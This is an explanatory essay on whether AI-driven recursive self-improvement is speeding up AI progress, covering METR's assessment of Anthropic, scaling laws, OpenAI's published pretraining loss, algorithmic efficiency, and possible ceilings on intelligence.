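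A month later, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. He seemed to be disagreeing with his company, but he was using the term loosely, to mean that AI helps to build its successors.

His remarks may reflect a real change since October, but they could also be consistent with the earlier report, because AI can be responsible for much of a company's progress even if that progress is no faster than before. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace. In that case, progress would have slowed without AI, and the steady index would not show how much AI was contributing.

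The two companies may also differ in how well they use AI, or in how they measure progress. Neither has published enough data for outsiders to tell. The difference shows that having AI write most of the code isn't enough to measurably speed up progress.

### What can the acceleration tell us about friction?

Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks METR's assessment strongly supports the conclusion that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, and moderately supports the conclusion that progress will keep accelerating once it can.

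To assess the second, he divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour.

Davidson has changed his mind less about the stage where compute for experiments could become a bottleneck. If σ were as low as 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, so Anthropic would already be at the limit. He therefore thinks the assessment rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that appears a bit later, which he has always considered the most plausible kind.

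Tadepalli's argument weakens even this limited conclusion, because if compute for experiments grew along with labour, research effort could double however poorly one substitutes for the other. Buying more left and right shoes gives you more pairs, but it doesn't show that left shoes can replace right ones. Outsiders would need to know how much research compute Anthropic added to learn about the bottleneck.

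Davidson points out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration still has to explain why progress became faster. If it became faster because reasoning training made improvements easier to find, then research has been giving better returns than most people expected. That would also make strong feedback more likely, at least if there are more discoveries of the same kind to be made.

### Will the acceleration compound?

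Cotra draws a more dramatic conclusion. She argues that to double the pace of overall progress, AI must have made researchers about ten times as productive. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. Since training compute hasn't grown any faster, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Improving algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that figure, which is between 4 and 9 times.
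3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To maintain the new pace, the increase in labour must now be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

For the first step, suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, so effective compute grew ninefold a year. For progress to be twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold a year. If training compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, or triple three times a year instead of once.

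Cotra compares a tenfold gain here to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much more than giving each researcher a team of ten. She notes that the figure is very uncertain, but close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. Such reports are unreliable, so this agreement supports the figure only modestly. The second step also assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. If it grew in line with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, a two- to threefold rise in labour would have been enough to produce the initial speed-up.

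Cotra then asks what would happen if the acceleration compounded, so that better AI helped researchers build still better AI even sooner. By what she calls a "naive extrapolation", this would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

How much the speedup matters depends on whether it compounds. If progress stays at twice its old pace, the next three years will bring six years' worth. If the pace doubles again every year, they will bring 28 years' worth. The public data don't favour compounding, since both nostalgebraist's reading of the Epoch index and the trend lines on METR's chart show Anthropic's scores rising along a steeper straight line since late 2025, rather than a curve that keeps getting steeper. But a year is a short time, and the early part of a curve can look straight.

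Cotra's third step also makes compounding harder. Suppose the returns ratio is 1, so that efficiency grows as fast as research effort. If efficiency used to triple every year and now grows ninefold, research effort must also grow ninefold a year to sustain the new pace. If the other inputs grew as before, AI would have to become three times as helpful every year just to maintain that pace. Its contribution would have to grow even faster for progress to accelerate further.

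It isn't clear that AI's help is growing fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year on Anthropic's index. If those 29 points raised researchers' productivity from its level without AI to ten times that, each point added about 8%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15% more research effort per point, or about 7% if algorithms have been improving much faster than the usual estimate. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. It also favours Cotra because AI was already helping researchers before October 2025 and labour is only one part of research effort.

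The futurist Ramez Naam is far more sceptical. He argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, but he thinks improvements are getting harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

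His estimate is at the pessimistic end but not outlandish. The loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger on Cunningham and colleagues' rough central figures, but that rises to five times if labour contributes just a third of research effort.

Part of the disagreement is about which scale to use. On the Epoch index, ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points, so each further 15 points takes ten times as much compute as the last. This looks like severely diminishing returns on a chart of points against compute. But as with chess ratings, the importance of a gain depends on its effect, which for the feedback loop is how much more research an AI can do. If each point makes research 9% more productive, 15 points make it 3.6 times as productive, or eight times if each point adds 15%.

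Either case gives a power law, meaning that multiplying compute by ten always multiplies research productivity by the same factor. Productivity rises as compute to the power 0.56 if each point adds 9%, and to the power 0.91 if each point adds 15%. The test scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them how strong the feedback is.

Naam published his essay in September, six weeks before METR's assessment, and part of his case was that there were no signs of acceleration. That now looks wrong for Anthropic. His main claim could still be right, because a weak feedback loop can speed up research for years while a company keeps adding chips. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same, and he asks for better data. The most useful data would show how fast algorithms improve when AI gets better but the compute for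 experiments stays the same.

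## How do AI capabilities grow with compute and cost?

Nobody has published those data, but researchers have carefully measured a different part of the process: how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers use more compute to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the physicist Jared Kaplan and his colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the errors followed a simple formula:

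$$L = L_0\left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here *C* is the compute used for pretraining. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the finished model predicts text, and $L_0$ is the loss at a starting level of compute, $C_0$. Under this power law, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. Doubling compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

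Equal reductions in loss therefore get more and more expensive:

| Reduction in loss | Increase in compute for this step | Total increase so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.9 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 11 times | 87 times |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 14 times | 1,250 times |
| 0.7 to 0.6 | 22 times | 27,000 times |

Later versions of the formula include a minimum prediction error, because no model can predict every word a person will write. As a model's error approaches this minimum, reducing it further takes even more compute.

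*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a forum post from almost a decade after Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, infers from these laws that his k is below 1, so AI probably couldn't take off just by using more compute. But the feedback loop depends on how much more research an AI can do, which the scaling laws, like scores on the Epoch index, don't measure. If a millionfold increase in compute halved the loss, and that made an AI two million times as productive, its productivity would have grown more than its compute. The post acknowledges that the value of a lower loss is the main uncertainty.

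Its better point is that the exponent has stayed nearly constant over many factors of ten. This makes it unlikely that the returns to compute will suddenly jump just above human level, and is also some reason to doubt that they will suddenly collapse there.

### Why do small reductions in loss matter?

Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model is given "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. At a loss of 1, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, and at a loss of 0.7, about 50%.

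This small average improvement from 1,250 times as much compute can hide a large improvement on the few tokens that require real understanding, because many tokens are easy to guess, such as the bracket that closes a line of code. Small improvements also matter more in long tasks, where mistakes add up. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance.

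The Epoch index reflects this kind of useful ability better than loss does. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index at any level, so the index rises linearly when effective compute grows exponentially. By contrast, equal reductions in loss take larger and larger multiples of compute.

That is roughly what has happened. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The best scores of models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year. At 4.5 points per doubling, 14 points would take almost nine times as much effective compute, about what a company gets by tripling both its chips and its algorithmic efficiency. The match is weaker than it appears, because reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question.

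### What did OpenAI publish about its loss?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave outsiders a rare look at a leading company's progress in pretraining. It reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which Pachocki had kept out of their training. He hoped that developers would adopt loss as a shared measure for setting safety standards.

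The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the three models typically assigned the right token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Most of the later fall came in a few months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

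The scaling laws imply that if effective compute had kept growing at a constant rate, the loss would have fallen by a little less each year. So either something changed or the measurements are misleading.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the recent pace, compared with almost three years at the old pace. But nobody knows what a model will be able to do at a given loss. When the figures came out, Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

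### Why did the loss fall faster?

OpenAI's chart shows when each model came out but not how much compute went into it, so we can't tell from the chart whether the acceleration required new ideas. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the recent models used far more compute than their predecessors, that alone might explain the acceleration. He also mentions that developers work on how much code to include in the training text. A model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better, even if it was no better at anything else.

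The 2020 formula gives a rough check on how unusual OpenAI's progress was. If it applied to this code, going from 0.99 to 0.76 would take about 200 times as much effective compute. A company whose effective compute grew ninefold a year would get there in about two and a half years, but OpenAI took about four. The exponent for code could be quite different. Still, the slow progress in the years before 2026 seems to need explaining at least as much as the rapid progress in the months since.

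gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation for both. OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas that people had found, and used chips it already had to train several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks METR should have considered it.

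Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. We would expect this if OpenAI was catching up. But if both companies sped up, OpenAI's past troubles can't be the whole explanation. Help from AI or better chips could have sped up both.

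The shape of OpenAI's curve may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord raised this concern, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new method used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model would have about 5% more loss per token, because each token would carry more information. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress made in 2024 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

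Even a curve of loss against compute would not show whether people or AI had found the better methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would test more directly whether the feedback loop caused the acceleration.

### Why didn't capability scores speed up too?

Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index of capabilities shows a change of pace to match the fall in OpenAI's loss. The record on Epoch's index rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year, which is hardly more than before.

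The earlier years show the opposite pattern. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but their score on the Epoch index rose from 126 to 153. At 4.5 points per doubling, that 27-point gain would take 64 times the effective compute.

Much of the difference comes from training that loss doesn't measure. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards a model for successful attempts. By his account, large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on measures such as the Epoch index while hardly changing the loss. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 didn't show up in its models' pretraining loss.

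Three METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem or correct a mistake. A model could improve greatly at this without getting better at predicting the next token. One of Epoch AI's results fits this hypothesis. Epoch looked for acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found none on WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A model that had mainly learned to use many steps well would gain less on such a test.

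This suggests that the two sources of progress alternated, at least at OpenAI. If pretraining improved much faster in 2026 while the index kept rising at the same rate, other improvements may have slowed down, the lower loss may have improved capabilities less than expected, or the index may have missed some of the gain. In any of these cases, loss falling seven times as fast would not mean that AI was getting better at research seven times as fast.

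### Is AI getting cheaper?

Scaling laws describe steeply rising costs, yet AI keeps getting cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For some scores, the cost has fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall.

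The price of an existing level of AI ability can fall while the cost of reaching a new level rises. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 144.6 on the Epoch index. By April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which is small enough to run on a powerful home computer, scored 145.0, but the record had risen to 161.7. Customers could save a great deal of money if they were content with the earlier level of ability, but might have saved nothing if they always wanted the latest AI.

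Raising the record by another 14 points takes almost nine times as much effective compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient in the meantime, developers still need nearly three times as much physical compute. Cheap models depend partly on expensive ones, because developers often train a small model on the answers of a large one.

A falling price matters for recursive self-improvement because it lets a company run many more copies of last year's AI on the same chips, which is the kind of gain the Jones model assumes. But it doesn't mean the company can build a smarter AI without spending more.

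The price also doesn't measure algorithmic efficiency, because prices fall when chips get cheaper and when competition cuts profit margins. Neither of these would help a company with a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency had grown 13-fold a year while research effort tripled, the returns ratio would be about 2.3, far above the threshold for acceleration. But Tadepalli, who tried to measure compute instead of price, estimated that efficiency grew only 2.5-fold a year.

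### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much partly because they measure different things:

| What the estimate measures | Average gain per year |
|---|---|
| Price of a given benchmark score (Epoch AI) | 13 times |
| All improvements in method combined, at the high end | 10 times |
| Compute to reach a given level in pretraining, the usual estimate | 3 times |
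| Progress towards GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2.5 times |
| Gains in large training runs, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.2 times |
| The part of those gains that didn't depend on scale | 1.09 times |

The last two rows come from the retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. In those experiments, only a factor of about 2.6 in the gain was independent of scale. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run.

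Scaling laws explain how this can happen. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.05 and a new one has an exponent of 0.06, and the two perform equally well in a small run. In a run 1,000 times as large, the old method would need about four times as much compute to match the new one. In a run a million times as large, it would need about 16 times as much. If a company tripled the size of its runs every year, its efficiency would rise by about 25% a year from this discovery alone.

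Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may therefore come from having more chips. This matters a great deal for self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition happens on a fixed stock of chips. If research effort triples every year while efficiency on a fixed stock of chips grows by only 9%, the returns ratio is about 0.08.

That figure is surely too pessimistic. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen much faster than that, although GPT-2 was tiny by today's standards. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this fall to better algorithms, but they define it as a fall in training time, which faster chips would also shorten. Davidson agrees that progress might be much slower if training runs stopped growing. He counts METR's failure to find any bottleneck at Anthropic as evidence against this, but Anthropic's training compute was still growing at the time, so METR couldn't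 see what would happen if it stopped.

Past averages may also include gains that developers can't repeat. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from the training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Once a developer has done either of these, doing it again would bring little further gain.

He calculates that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion happens in his model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Companies could supply much of the missing information by retraining an old model at several scales with their latest methods and publishing how much compute it took.

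### How long can the inputs keep growing?

The straight line on the Epoch index has depended on exponential growth in compute, which can't continue forever. Suppose a company triples its compute every year, and each year's chips do 1.5 times as much for the same money and electricity. Its spending and power use must double every year. If it starts with $10 billion and one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, after ten years it would need $10 trillion and 1,000 gigawatts. The money is about a third of what the American economy produces in a year, and the power is about twice the country's average output of electricity. Better chips or a much larger economy could postpone the limit, but not by many years at this rate of growth.

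Data could run short as well. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers get the best results when they increase model size and training text in equal proportion, so a hundred times as much compute calls for about ten times as much text. The internet may not have that much good text. But Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress has worked by getting more out of the same data. If that continues, better methods could make up for some of the shortage.

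These limits would probably slow progress gradually. At 4.5 points per doubling, tripling physical compute each year adds about 7 points to the Epoch index, and tripling efficiency adds another 7. If growth in compute slowed to 20% a year, its contribution would fall to about 1 point. Efficiency would then have to grow more than sevenfold a year, instead of threefold, to keep the index rising by 14 points. If many efficiency gains appear only in larger runs, slower growth in compute would also make that increase in efficiency harder to achieve.

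## Is there a ceiling on intelligence, and how far above humans?

A shortage of money, power or data can slow AI's progress for years, but progress can pick up again once the shortage ends, whereas a ceiling is permanent. Ord lists six possible ceilings and warns that people often think only about the highest, the limit of intelligence itself. An intelligence explosion might level off far below that limit, without producing the all-knowing or perfectly rational AI that people picture when they assume it would go all the way.

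### How high are the possible ceilings?

Even a perfect reasoner would have limits. It couldn't call a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time, and a strong chess player could beat it if it started without its queen. It would also need experiments. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues nobody could work out how cells age just by thinking about already published papers. He is probably right, but a more intelligent scientist might need far fewer new experiments.

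This ceiling is further above human ability in some tasks than in others. Most adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but nobody comes close to a computer at multiplying large numbers.

A given amount of energy and matter can support only so much intelligence, but this ceiling could be extremely high. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and Ord notes that it is only one of 200 billion stars in our galaxy. An AI that needed a galaxy's resources would take a very long time to reach them.

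The ceiling for today's type of computer chip is much lower. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional silicon chips could become only about 200 times more energy-efficient. At 4.5 points per doubling, 200 times as much compute would add about 34 points to the Epoch index, which is what the record gains in two and a half years at its recent pace. Companies could still build more chips or switch to another kind. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A leading AI chip uses over 100 million times that much for one arithmetic operation. Each operation involves many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that, but probably still large.

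Nobody has worked out a similar limit for neural networks, but the human brain learns language from far less data than they do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while developers train leading language models on more than ten trillion, or 100,000 times as many. The comparison overstates the gap, since children also learn from what they see and touch, and evolution prepared their brains to learn language. Still, it suggests that today's learning methods are far from the best possible.

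Training data might set the lowest ceiling, at least for some skills. Ord mentions knowledge that people can't easily put into words, which AI can't learn from text because nobody has written it down. Learners also need to find out whether they were right. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a 1992 review by Shanteau of which professions develop expertise. Chess masters and weather forecasters develop it because they get quick, clear feedback, but stockbrokers and clinical psychologists mostly don't. AI would also lack good feedback in those last two fields. In chess and mathematics, it can play against itself or test its proofs with a proof checker, so it isn't limited to what people know.

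Finally, an explosion could stall below all these ceilings because of some weakness in the AI that started it. In that case, two explosions that began with different systems might end at very different levels of intelligence.

### What would "twice as intelligent" mean?

We can't measure these ceilings in multiples of human intelligence, because intelligence has no fixed unit. Chess ratings have the same problem. A player with an Elo rating of 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400 just because the number is twice as large. If chess federations added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the ratings would predict the same results, but the stronger player's rating would be only about 1.6 times the weaker player's.

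Elo ratings are logarithmic, so we could instead measure skill by the odds of winning, though neither scale is the correct one. Measured by odds, a player with a 120-point lead is twice as good as their opponent, and a player with a 1,400-point lead is more than 3,000 times as good.

The choice of scale can affect whether intelligence seems to have a ceiling. Suppose an AI fails at one task in 100, and its developers improve it until it fails at one in 1,000. Its success rate rises only from 99% to 99.9%, but the average number of tasks between failures rises tenfold. If it became perfectly reliable, its success rate would stop at 100%, while the number of tasks between failures would become infinite. Ord uses a similar example to show that infinite growth on one scale can correspond to a ceiling on another.

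Kevin Kelly's more basic objection is that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and not a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it has hidden thousands of acorns, which no person could do, yet people are better at most other things. He expects AI to be better than us in some ways and worse in others, because engineers can't make one design the best at everything.

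Kelly is right that no single number can describe a mind, but we can sometimes compare two minds without one. An AI that did everything better than any person would be more capable than people however we weighted the different abilities. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, adds that different abilities tend to go together, and that nobody doubts a person is smarter than a mouse. Kelly's prediction about trade-offs could still be right, but it looks less likely now that general-purpose models write software, forecast elections and prove theorems.

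Kelly also argues that intelligence must be finite, because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity is. He asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the limit. The question is reasonable, but a finite limit could still be far above human intelligence. The speed limit set by light, for example, is more than 20 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

### Do hard problems put the ceiling just above us?

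Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written in the GPT-4 era, observes that computers have a smaller advantage over people in chess than in multiplication. It suggests that the advantage might be smaller still in complex, open-ended work, perhaps because people are already nearing the point where the number of possibilities makes further improvement extremely difficult.

Computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size, seems to support this. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. There are 181,440 routes through 10 cities and about 60 million billion through 20. Good methods don't check every route, but in the hardest cases, every known method that guarantees the shortest route still requires work that grows exponentially with the number of cities. If each extra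 city doubled the work, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more cities in the same time, and one a million times as fast could handle only 20 more.

If most important problems were like this, an enormously more powerful AI would be only slightly more useful than a person. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern divides this argument into steps and disputes most of them.

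One reply is that people rarely need a perfect answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. Real problems are also often much easier than the worst cases the theory describes. For example, researchers have found the shortest possible route for one problem with 85,900 cities.

Gwern also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two solvers can face the same exponential growth while one runs a thousand times faster because it has better hardware or more carefully written code. This reply is weaker, since a thousandfold speedup lets a solver handle only ten more cities when the work grows exponentially. The reply works better when the work grows more slowly. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a computer a thousand times as fast can solve problems about 32 times as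 large.

The best reply is that a small advantage can decide a contest. In 2016, the top chess program, Komodo, had a rating of 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had peaked at 2,882. If we ignore draws, those ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94% of games against Carlsen at his best, and 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a delivery company that plans its routes 1% better than its rivals might take much of their business, because its profit margin may be only a few per cent.

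Naam once argued that self-improvement would stall because minds get harder to design as they get more intelligent. If the difficulty rises with the square of the mind's intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as the makers, which is 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern replies that the AI could always copy itself, so its successor would never have to be worse. It could also use more computing power to design the successor. Naam's calculation is about diminishing returns and doesn't show that there is a ceiling.

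Complexity theory sets limits on what AI can do, but the same limits apply to people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, says that machines could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, as long as their rules of thumb were better than ours. Computers became far better than people at chess and Go, which Gwern notes are hard in the same sense as the mathematical problems that Nathan Myhrvold, a former Microsoft executive, contrasted with them. Myhrvold thought those problems were so complicated that the people who work on them would never run out of work.

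### Does an unpredictable world put it there?

In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. Suppose a temperature forecast becomes useless once it is 4°C out, and errors double every day. How long it stays useful depends on how accurately forecasters measured the temperature at the start:

$$\text{useful time} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{largest acceptable error}}{\text{initial error}}\right)$$

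| Initial error | Useful time |
|---|---|
| 0.125°C | 5 days |
| 0.000125°C | 15 days |
| 0.000000125°C | 25 days |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends a forecast by only ten days. To forecast a year ahead, forecasters would need a first measurement more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as accurate, which is physically impossible however intelligent they are.

Real weather forecasts have improved about as slowly as this suggests. According to the Financial Times' *Is the world becoming more predictable?*, the best seven-day forecasts, which use AI, are now as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980. Forecasters gained those four days while the fastest computers became more than a billion times faster.

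Some writers conclude from such limits that extra intelligence soon stops being useful. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but points out that people may not be close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away, so most of the others were clearly well below the limit.

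Intelligence also has many uses that don't require long forecasts, such as proving mathematical theorems. Engineers can often control systems they can't predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without any forecast, by repeatedly measuring and correcting the temperature. Chaos limits how far ahead an AI could plan in some fields, but not how well it could respond as events unfolded.

### Are people near the limit in forecasting and persuasion?

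In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think that many fields have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because outcomes depend partly on chance, and that people are already close to this limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

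AI has nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of ten professional forecasters and ten bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The bots were behind by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest difference could easily be due to chance, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading another Metaculus competition in August. De Neufville had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete with the best people, though he now works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

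The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the AI systems were compared only with how superforecasters performed then. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The Metaculus results avoid this weakness because the professionals and the bots competed in the same season.

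We would expect AI to tie with the best people if nobody could do much better than them, but also if AI were passing through the human level on its way up. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) provides some evidence for a limit. None of the 527 forecasters, human or AI, that ForecastBench had tested by August reliably beat the market prices they were given. But a market price combines the judgement of many traders, so it can be more accurate than any one forecaster and still be far from the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays reports that people have used AI to beat prediction markets by large margins. These reports are anecdotes, and people who lost money had less reason to come forward.

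Near the limit, even a useful improvement would look small. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who forecasts 70% will score 0.21 on average, and someone who forecasts 60% will score 0.22. The 0.21 is irreducible error, so better forecasting can remove only the other 0.01. Yet if a bet paid $1 when the event happened, the second person would pay at most 60 cents for it, although it would be worth 70 cents. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that AI will never score much better than people, and still underestimate how much the difference matters.

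Their prediction about forecasting has held so far, since no AI has clearly outperformed the best people. But the bots nearly closed the gap in about a year, and nothing in the results suggests they are about to stop improving.

There is less evidence about persuasion. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. This doesn't test the prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a debate topic. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this criticism of earlier experiments, in which the most that people stood to lose was a £20 bonus. Researchers can't ethically persuade people to do themselves serious harm, so the prediction may be hard to test.

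### How much room is there above us in other fields?

Biology limits brains in ways that don't apply to computers. A nerve cell can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip runs through billions of cycles in that time. People can also keep very little in mind at once. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. Computer models can include tens of thousands of variables.

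Larger simulations aren't always much better, though. Klein describes a professor who used only three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. His main mistake was to assume that the government would close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. Sotala suggests adding the government's caution as a fourth variable. An AI with more working memory could make many such corrections, but it is unclear how much they would improve its predictions.

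The differences in ability between people are another reason to doubt that we are at the ceiling. Everyone who has mastered noughts and crosses plays it equally well, because they have all reached the limit. In chess, even the best players differ in skill. According to data collected by the researcher Katja Grace and discussed on Slate Star Codex, chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. They then kept improving, and nothing special happened when they passed the world champion.

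Grace attributes the wide range of human intelligence to mutations, carried by everyone, that make the brain work slightly worse. If so, nobody has even the best possible human brain. The physicist Stephen Hsu has calculated that ideal genes could produce a person 100 standard deviations more intelligent than average. That figure is hard to take literally because it assumes the effects of thousands of genes would keep adding up. But a much smaller gain would still make someone more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

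Narayanan and Kapoor explain AI's success at chess by its speed, and say that speed doesn't matter for most work. Their explanation doesn't fit every case. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins, where earlier methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI isn't more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have its help. But that means counting everything AI can do as a human ability. A beginner with a chess program can beat the world champion, but only by playing the moves the program suggests.

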